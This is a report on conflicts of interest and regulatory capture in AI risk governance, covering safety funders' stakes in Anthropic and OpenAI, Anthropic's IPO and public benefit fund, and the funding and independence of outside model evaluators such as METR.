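# Conflicts of interest in AI risk governance: funders, AI companies, evaluators and governments

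## What counts as a conflict of interest, and when does influence become capture?

AI risk governance means judging how dangerous advanced AI systems are and deciding what limits to place on them. Many of the people who do this work have investments, past or future jobs, or close friends at the companies whose systems they judge. These ties prompt accusations that safety researchers exaggerate dangers to please their funders, that evaluators go easy on companies whose cooperation they need, that companies ask for regulation to shut out rivals, and that opponents of regulation are protecting their investments. Judging whether such accusations are fair requires some specific terms, most of which are older than AI.

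In this report, funders are the foundations, donors and grant advisers that pay for AI safety research, evaluation or advocacy. Frontier AI companies (or labs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test those models or review the companies' safety practices. Government bodies write and enforce the rules, and some of them, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models. Advocacy groups try to persuade legislators and voters to support stricter or looser AI rules.

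### Conflict of interest

The standard vocabulary comes from medicine, where drug companies pay some of the doctors who test and prescribe their products. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary one, such as financial gain. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about the primary one. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee built on his work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, and defined a conflict as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence.

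A conflict of interest exists whether or not it affects anyone's conduct. A safety researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict even if she reports on its models with perfect honesty. If the shares distort her report, the report is biased, and the committee noted that this can happen without the person being aware of it. The committee treated actual distortion as a different kind of offence, one that might amount to malpractice, scientific misconduct or kickbacks and that calls for different procedures. Corruption in the ordinary sense also requires someone to knowingly exchange a favour for a reward. The committee disliked the phrase "perceived conflict" because it implies that no real conflict exists until somebody has behaved badly.

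The National Academies committee argued that outsiders can't reliably judge motives, and that trying to would require an intrusive inquiry into a great many small decisions. This was its answer to a common response from people told they have a conflict, which is to point to their record and say they would never let money sway them. A better response is to ask to be judged on their work instead of their finances. That might be enough in a field where anyone could check the work, but most people who rely on expert judgments can't check them, and the few who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many judgments are also close calls in which a competent person could have gone either way, and whether a new AI model is safe enough to release looks like one of them.

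Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more latitude in deciding. One of the committee's examples is a stake in a small biotechnology company, which could become very valuable or worthless depending on the results of a clinical trial. Potential harm grows with the reach of the decision, but independent review reduces it if the reviewers have no conflicts of their own. By these criteria, an evaluator would have a severe conflict if they owned stock in the maker of a model with millions of users and nobody else repeated their tests.

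The committee acknowledged that rule-writers concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, recognition or loyalty to friends, not because it is necessarily more corrupting. A conflict-of-interest policy for AI that covers only payments will therefore miss friendships. The committee also did not want institutions to remove every conflict. As an exception, it would let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial if safe testing needed that scientist's knowledge. AI companies can make a similar argument about their own staff, who know the models better than anyone outside does.

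The committee called a clash between two duties a conflict of obligation. It is not a conflict of interest, because neither duty is a private advantage. A doctor whose patient has a contagious disease, for example, owes the patient confidentiality and owes other people protection. An evaluator who has promised a company secrecy and then finds something the public ought to know faces a similar conflict. If the evaluator also fears losing the company as a client, there is a conflict of interest as well.

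### Regulatory capture

A conflict of interest belongs to a person or an organisation. Regulatory capture happens to a policy when a regulated industry's influence produces an outcome that serves the industry at the public's expense.

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of regulatory capture in 1971, in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that industries acquire regulation and that it then operates mainly for their benefit. His examples included state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. He also thought one could infer a rule's purpose by finding out who gained from it.

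Two Harvard scholars, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this proves far too much. They borrow an objection from the economist Roger Noll: every regulation redistributes income, so somebody always gains, and a search for winners cannot fail. To establish capture, they say, an argument ought to supply:

1. a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that somebody could show it to be wrong;
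2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intentional action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited is no substitute for the third item, showing that it helped cause the shift. An 1892 letter that scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture is not sufficient proof. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and would lean further towards the railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that this is a prediction by an interested party and gives no direct evidence of what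 the commission then did. They also doubt the proof in what is probably the best American candidate, the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board and its restrictions on new airlines, again because the evidence that the industry helped cause the shift is weak.

This is a high bar, and they accept that it will miss some real cases because they think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake. Others can reasonably prefer to risk over-diagnosis in a field where waiting for proof could be harmful. The disagreement matters less once we separate accusations from precautions. Accusing an industry of having captured a regulator requires all three items, but the risk alone is enough to justify a rule that keeps a regulator from owning shares in the companies it oversees.

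Capture can lead to more regulation or less. Stigler was thinking of protective rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think much of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this. People have made both accusations about AI. Carpenter and Moss's definition focuses on industry, but they allow that other interests, such as unions or activists, could capture a regulator too. The test therefore applies to foundations and safety groups, as well as to investors who oppose regulation.

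They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where influence has reduced a rule's benefit but the rule still does net good. The distinction matters because, they complain, people who allege capture tend to go straight to calling for abolition. Showing that a frontier AI company shaped a safety law in its own favour would be a reason to examine the law closely and perhaps amend it, but scrapping it would require a further argument.

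### Cultural capture

An industry may be able to capture its regulators without paying or threatening anyone, through shared outlook, status and social ties. James Kwak developed this idea, called cultural capture, with bank regulators in mind in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. According to the economics publication ProMarket, Kwak argues that the financial sector won over US agencies before the crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially.

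Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from a regulator simply agreeing with the industry. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, called making this distinction the hard part of writing the paper. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have too many causes and data on whose children go to school together are hard to find.

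Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as other kinds of capture. They count a change in the intellectual climate only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately set out to produce it for their own benefit. That standard seems right for an accusation, but it excludes a shared outlook that nobody engineered, which can mislead a regulator just as badly. This matters in AI, where officials, researchers and company staff may have trained together and may worry about the same things. Their closeness alone doesn't establish capture, but it may still be a conflict of interest, since the National Academies committee lists loyalty to friends as a secondary interest.

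### What experts said about AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, brought this literature to AI. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, of which they list 15. They reviewed what AI governance scholars had written about capture and collected press reports and other public material. The first author then held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation. (One was a group interview, so the number of people was a little higher.) Each interviewee saw a table of mechanisms and said which mattered most in AI policy. The paper gives these counts for nine of them:

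| Channel | How it works | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems, measures and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners or panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote academics, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select what officials learn about their systems | 9 |
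| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies or investors give to campaigns or to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall standards committees and other procedures | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies flood officials with more comments than they can assess | 1 |

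Agenda-setting is a broad category. Interviewees described companies arguing that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and companies publishing their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for law. Wei and colleagues add that these policies can be useful and that the companies behind them can be sincere. On academia, one researcher recalled asking a group at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with Google's laboratory DeepMind, and a large share had.

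Despite this, most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them doubted that AI companies were trying to, because at the time, in early 2024, the companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully.

The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies use it or whether it changed a law. Interviewees saw the table beforehand, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random and drew partly on referrals from people the authors knew. The authors approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so those companies had no chance to respond. They also studied only corporate influence, which leaves out funders, and set aside cases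 in which industry influence might benefit the public. The first author was a fellow at RAND, a US think tank, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. The authors disclosed these ties, which are not evidence that they got anything wrong.

The figures on lobbying are firmer. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. This is evidence of action, the third item on Carpenter and Moss's list, but not of a policy shift. A more specific case came up independently in two of the interviews. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from requirements. The intent is clear enough, but to call this capture, one would still have to argue that the exemption was bad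 for the public and show that the lobbying changed the law.

The first item may be the hardest to supply for AI. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts diverged on the rest. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first can agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether a weakened rule counts as capture.

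### Money, equity, careers and access

Most disputes about who can judge AI risk fairly involve four kinds of tie. The plainest is money. Wei and colleagues report that technology companies have helped pay for staff posts in government. The second is equity, meaning an ownership stake. A grantmaker with shares in a frontier AI company gains when the company's value rises, whatever the grants are for. The third is careers, since people can be tied to an organization by jobs they have held or hope to get. For example, a top aide to the US Senate leader Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which then had two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, while every other company had at most one. The fourth is access, meaning permission to see what one is supposed to judge. An evaluator can test an unreleased model only while its maker allows it, and a harsh report could put the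 next test at risk.

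## Who pays for AI safety work, and what do the payers own?

Much of the private money for AI safety work comes from a few people who got rich in technology, several of whom have also owned part of a frontier AI company. The biggest source is the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give it away through a foundation called Good Ventures, largely on the advice of a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, whose staff find and investigate promising projects. Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has close links to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give wherever their money will do the most good.

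Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor. He backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given about $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter investigation of the field's finances. Longview Philanthropy has directed $198 million towards reducing AI risk, according to the same investigation. Longview advises wealthy donors and runs funds they can pay into, so most of the money it directs comes from them.

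The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become bigger than any of these. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would hold about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also said the foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on what it called AI resilience. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation about $13 billion.

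### How much of the field depends on one funder

Published totals for Open Philanthropy's giving disagree widely. In a November 2025 story carried by The Independent (*Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free...*), the Associated Press reported that it had given more than $580 million to build up research on catastrophic risks from AI, out of more than $4 billion for all causes. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the AI safety figure at about $336 million since 2017, but later gives the same figure as the total for every cause since 2011, which can't be right. A year after its first report, the AP put the total for all causes above $8 billion, in a story carried by KSL. One year of grants is unlikely to explain the doubling, since the organisation, now called Coefficient, expected to give only about $1 billion in 2026. The two AP totals may count different things.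 For example, only one may include money from outside donors.

The AP's figure of $580 million for AI safety is the safer one to use, because its reporters interviewed the people who run Coefficient. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses the lower figure and puts Coefficient's share of all tracked AI safety funding at 30 to 40%. If we substitute $580 million and leave everyone else's giving unchanged, the share rises to between 43 and 54%. This correction is rough, since the two counts may cover different years and kinds of grant, but with either figure Coefficient supplies a very large part of the field's money.

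Some grantees depend even more on Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has received about $25 million from the same funder. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. A charity may record all of a multi-year grant in the first year, so the drop doesn't show that a funder withdrew, but it does show how much a grantee's revenue can depend on a few funding decisions.

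The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, described the market in May 2026 as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, so he had reason to be unhappy with it. Still, he was describing a real conflict of interest for grantees. A researcher whose salary depends on the next grant has a reason to guess what the funder would like to hear, even if the funder has never asked for anything.

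The dependence extends to government research and to the press. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy. The AI news outlet Transformer reported in detail on Coefficient's ties to Anthropic in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* It disclosed in the same article that Coefficient is its primary funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher.

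### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a little-known nonprofit lab. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, took it. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI, was advising Open Philanthropy.

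The Amodeis and five colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and Daniela Amodei its president. She is now married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. According to Transformer, he led the latest rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling dangerous models. So a founder of the field's biggest funder now helps write the safety rules of a company that some of the funder's grantees assess.

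Karnofsky has left Coefficient and, as an Anthropic employee, can't approve its grants, but he still has relationships with people on its staff. A grantmaker who considers him a friend or mentor, or who hopes to follow him to Anthropic, could find it awkward to fund a project designed to embarrass the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looked for signs that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants and found none.

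The donors' own shares give them a more direct interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This addresses the most obvious concern, that Moskovitz might steer safety grants to make himself richer, but the nonprofit still has more to spend when Anthropic does well. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake, so if it funds AI safety work, outsiders cannot tell that its grantees depend on Anthropic's value.

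Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says he attends the company's board meetings as an observer. A June 2026 news report, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, still named him among the early investors who could gain from a flotation. How much he holds now is unclear. A financial stake creates a conflict of interest even if he bought it, as he may well have, because he worried about AI and wanted to keep an eye on the lab.

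### What Coefficient Giving's conflict policy requires

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also goes too far in claiming that no mechanism exists to keep Karnofsky's role from influencing grants, because there is a conflict-of-interest policy. According to the public summary that Open Philanthropy posted before it changed its name, the policy applies to all staff and has stricter rules for those who investigate grants.

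Each grant investigator must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, professional mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team reviews the list, decides which conflicts are serious and sets a remedy for each. From mildest to strongest, the remedies are telling the grant's other approvers, having an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and recusal. The choice depends partly on how intense the conflict is and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. At the start of each investigation, the investigator must make sure that their manager and the other approvers know about any conflict.

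Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or use confidential information to trade in any company. They should refuse gifts from grantees where they politely can, and must disclose any worth more than $50.

This is a serious policy by the standards of the medical literature, especially because it covers friendship as well as money, but it has three weaknesses. First, investigators disclose conflicts to colleagues and lawyers inside the organisation, so a rejected applicant or a reader of a grantee's report has no way to learn that the investigator was close to someone at Anthropic. Second, some overlaps are easy to miss. A grant to Anthropic would obviously count as one for a friend of Karnofsky's, but Coefficient's more sensitive decisions concern groups that test Anthropic or campaign against it, and the summary leaves it to the investigator and the lawyers to notice that such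 a decision would affect a friend's employer. Third, the summary covers staff but not the donors' holdings.

Bringing in an independent reviewer also assumes that one exists. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior. In a field that small, the replacement may be friends with the same people as the original reviewer.

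### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's flotation has raised the amount at stake from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions. According to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), the flotation in November 2026 was the largest in history, and its price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised a large part of their shares to charity, and the company has set aside more shares for the same purpose.

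The table's figure for the founders comes from the AP, via KSL. The other figures come from TechCrunch, via UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Source of money | Approximate value | Who picks the recipients | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion, at $83 a share | The seven founders | The pledge is not binding |
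| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Each employee | Employees may not follow through |
| Company match for employees' gifts | $53 billion | Each employee | Anthropic pays only if the employee gives |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion, at $95 a share | Anthropic | Anthropic need not give the money away |

The founders' pledge alone is almost 200 times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by November 2025, so 1% of it would be about twice that amount. Nobody knows whether the founders will give that much to AI safety. The pledge doesn't specify recipients, and charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are among those hoping for a share.

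Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes the founders' pledges as non-binding promises to give the shares away "eventually". Based on the AP's figure, the seven founders together hold about $140 billion, so keeping the pledge would still leave them about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. They sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, worth at least $1.9 billion. The sale doesn't break the pledge, which lets them keep a fifth of their equity.

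According to the prospectus, Anthropic's founders jointly own a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mint reports that a founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the flotation before losing their say in that share. The founders can therefore keep their pledge to give without losing control of the company. They could also end up running Anthropic with very little of their own money in it, which might make them freer to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

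About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share-matching scheme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give and one for each share that newer staff give. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before the end of September. TechCrunch's two estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1.

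Most of this money will arrive slowly. Many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and some will give through donor-advised funds, which are charity-run accounts that pay out later on the donor's recommendation. But pledging affects employees' voting power immediately. Anthropic gives employees special shares that carry votes on a few matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, says employees get these shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity.

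TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, some of which might one day review Anthropic. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out, in remarks that Transformer quotes, that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. The budget of such a nonprofit can depend on the value of Anthropic shares even if it owns none.

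### What owning the shares does to a funder

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. It holds 846,840,960 shares, a little under 5% of Anthropic. Anthropic says it might use the fund for large gifts to nonprofits, for direct payments to particular groups of people, or to deal with AI's effects on jobs. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The announced purposes would not prevent the fund from paying for research that is critical of Anthropic, and a company sincere about safety might want it to.

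But the money for all that research would have to come from Anthropic shares. At about $95 each, the fund's shares are worth about $80 billion. If the fund gave $20 million to researchers who then found that a new Anthropic model was too dangerous to sell, and the news lowered the share price by 1%, the fund would lose about $800 million, or forty times the grant.

This matters even if nobody at the fund is greedy. A manager who wants to help workers who have lost their jobs to AI now has $800 million less to do it with. The same goes for a founder who sincerely intends to spend billions on fighting malaria. In the National Academies committee's terms, the founder's remaining fifth creates a conflict of interest, while the pledged four-fifths looks more like a conflict of obligation, a clash between two duties. Giving the money away changes the kind of pressure on the founder's judgment but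 may not reduce it much, since an altruist can find it easier to rationalise protecting a share price than someone who would spend the money on themselves.

Owning Anthropic shares can give the fund a financial reason to support the company's critics. If an accident caused by Anthropic's models would halve the share price, the fund stands to lose $40 billion, and paying for an early warning would cost far less. The conflict of interest arises with harms to other people that don't affect the share price, and with research that supports slowing Anthropic down for everyone's benefit. The fund would take the least financial risk by supporting critics of OpenAI and Google.

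Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value has risen by half from a set baseline, according to Anthropic's statement as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund*. Mint reads the prospectus the same way and adds that 2% is a maximum. Some reports wrongly imply that the increase is automatic, which would strengthen the incentive. If the baseline is the offer price, as UA.News reports, the first increase becomes possible at $124.50 a share. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105 billion, and another 2% of the company would add roughly $42 billion.

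So when the share price is just below a threshold, bad news could cost the fund far more than the fall in value of its existing shares, provided that the board would otherwise have made the transfer. The later thresholds are less certain. The second is about $187 a share if each 50% rise is measured from the previous threshold, or $166 if each is measured from the original price.

#### Selling the shares

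If the fund sold its Anthropic shares and bought a broad mix of investments, the dangerous-model discovery would cost it almost nothing. But selling quickly might push the price down, because the fund owns nearly 90% as many shares as the 956 million Anthropic sold to the public in its flotation. The fund would also miss any later rise in the price, leaving less money for the causes it supports. A schedule of sales fixed in advance would help limit the effect on the price, and would stop anyone from accusing the fund of selling just before a damaging report came out.

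Selling would not make the fund independent, because Anthropic would still own it. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund has no obligation to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back. Coefficient Giving is also a limited liability company, so the legal form is weak evidence of whether a funder means to give. But that form gives a grantee no assurance that the money will still be there after a harsh report.

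#### Appointing independent trustees

Independent trustees could choose the grants. A possible model is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. However, the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

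Trustees like these could turn down a request from Anthropic without losing money of their own. But if the fund kept its shares, they would know that a damaging finding about Anthropic would shrink the budget they were responsible for. If Anthropic could replace them or withdraw the money, they would have to worry about that too. To be a credible source of money for Anthropic's critics, the fund would need to sell the shares and give the proceeds irrevocably to people Anthropic can't remove.

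Anthropic may yet do some of this. In October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reported that the company would say more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

### "EA as a Moloch nobody chose"

People who distrust these arrangements often talk as if someone must be secretly controlling them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is weak evidence for that, because Coefficient might have turned her down for thinking that her campaign won't work or that a pause is a bad idea, even if nobody there had any ties to Anthropic. Elmore also has a financial interest, since she wanted the money.

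A more careful version of the worry doesn't need anyone to serve Anthropic on purpose. In March 2026 an essay titled "EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose" appeared on an online forum. (EA is effective altruism. Moloch, the name of an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children, is shorthand in these circles for a bad result that everyone's incentives produce and nobody wants.) *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises the essay's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

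1. Effective altruism persuades talented people that AI is dangerous, and some of them go to work at AI companies.
2. The companies become enormously valuable and the employees get rich.
3. The employees give money away through advisers and funds that the same movement built.
4. Some of it reaches organisations that judge the companies where the donors made their money.
5. Organisations whose work is compatible with those companies' plans find it easier to raise money, while those that want to stop the companies find it harder.

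The first two steps have happened, and the third has begun. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, which gives some idea of how closely the groups overlap. The fourth step is likely once employees can donate their shares. The fifth, which matters most, is a prediction.

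Donations from Anthropic employees, taken together, could plausibly favour some views of AI risk over others, even if the employees don't all agree. Someone who thought Anthropic was making the world much worse would probably not work there, so its employees are already a selected group. They also get their information about AI from one another, and their savings depend on the company. Small differences in funding can compound, because an organisation that can pay people produces more research, which helps it raise more money.

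Even if every step were true, this would not be regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires intentional action by the industry. The essay's main point is that nobody intended anything. It is better seen as a conflict of interest of the field as a whole. That is a weaker charge, but it calls for precautions without proof that anyone misbehaved.

One reply is that few other donors came forward. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety work when there was hardly any money to be made from it, and has since asked other donors to contribute. Coefficient published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders". The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been a leading backer of effective altruism, collapsed in 2022. Its collapse removed about $32 million a year from AI safety and left its funding more concentrated. If Good Ventures had stayed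 away to avoid any appearance of conflict, much of the research might not exist.

This defence explains why the concentration arose and gives a good reason not to blame Coefficient for it, but a grantee with only one possible funder is in the same position whatever the reason. The defence is also getting weaker as other money arrives. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, launched a $500 million programme called Humanity AI in October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). The programme will spend an average of $100 million a year for five years on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. That is a lot by the field's standards, though most of those subjects are not closely related to testing whether a model is dangerous.

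The other reply is that nobody has found a grant that these ties altered. The accusers should take this more seriously than they do. The relationships have been public for years, people in the field readily criticise one another, and rejected applicants have good reason to speak up, so an explicit instruction to spare Anthropic would have had a fair chance of leaking.

Looking for a single corrupted grant would miss subtler kinds of influence. When a grant investigator rejects a proposal because it seems unpromising, outsiders can't tell whether friendship influenced that judgment, and the investigator may not know either. Some people will also have decided not to write a proposal because they guessed it was hopeless.

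A better test would compare many applications of similar quality, as judged by people with no ties to the funders or the companies. Researchers could check whether proposals that could lead to binding limits on Anthropic did worse than those that could lead to limits on its rivals. This comparison helps to separate favouritism from a general dislike of regulation. Coefficient has the records needed, including rejected applications and investigators' lists of conflicts, and it could let an outside auditor use them without publishing details of anyone's friendships. The best time to start would be before the spring of 2027, when many Anthropic employees become free to donate most of their shares.

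## How independent are the organisations that evaluate AI companies?

Some AI safety funding pays for third-party evaluators. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but an evaluator needs the company's permission to learn how the company trained a model, what its unreleased models can do, or whether its staff have caught a model misbehaving. An evaluator that relies on the company's continuing permission has access dependence, even if it takes no money from the company.

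The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews companies' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates how AI systems behave and builds tools for doing so. SaferAI rates companies' risk management, mostly from what they publish. Two others are businesses. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Goodfire is a startup that studies what happens inside AI models.

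### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies give it access and tokens (the units in which they sell the use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The tokens are worth money, so they are a form of corporate support, but METR could still pay its staff without them. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. That is roughly four times the $17 million in pooled philanthropic money announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

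METR also tells potential donors that it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Because the rule covers gifts made at an employee's direction, it applies to the donor-advised funds that some Anthropic employees will use, so METR will have to turn down its share of what could be the field's largest new source of money. Its willingness to give up that money is good evidence that it takes the problem seriously. As worded, though, the rule doesn't cover former employees or investors who never worked at the companies, and some of the field's biggest donors have owned part of Anthropic.

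Conflicts of interest that arise from evaluators' career prospects are harder to regulate than those that arise from donations. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, which should make its staff less tempted by job offers from the labs, although the labs can also offer shares, which METR can't.

METR keeps some facts relevant to its independence confidential. Its policy, *How we protect confidential information* (2026), describes six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within METR, and covers funding and relationships with labs as well as access to unreleased models. Donors may have good reasons for wanting privacy. But readers need to know about funding and relationships to judge whether METR is independent, so each such fact it withholds makes its reports a little harder to trust.

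Even the $71 million may depend partly on access. Donors presumably support METR in part because companies show it things that other people can't see. If the companies stopped, METR could carry on for years with the money it has, but raising more would be harder.

### The evaluators' own standards

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in, and METR contributed to it. Evaluators therefore helped write the standard for their own independence, as professions often do, and had an interest in setting one they could meet.

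By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories wanted all frontier AI companies to accept at least these conditions:

1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, has other significant commercial business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
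2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak freely to the company's board.
4. Companies don't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

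More than 100 people had signed the letter when it first appeared, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The chief executive of Transluce, the executive director of SaferAI and a member of METR's policy staff also signed, all in a personal capacity. Evaluators stand to gain work and influence if companies have to give them access, but the conditions would restrict evaluators too.

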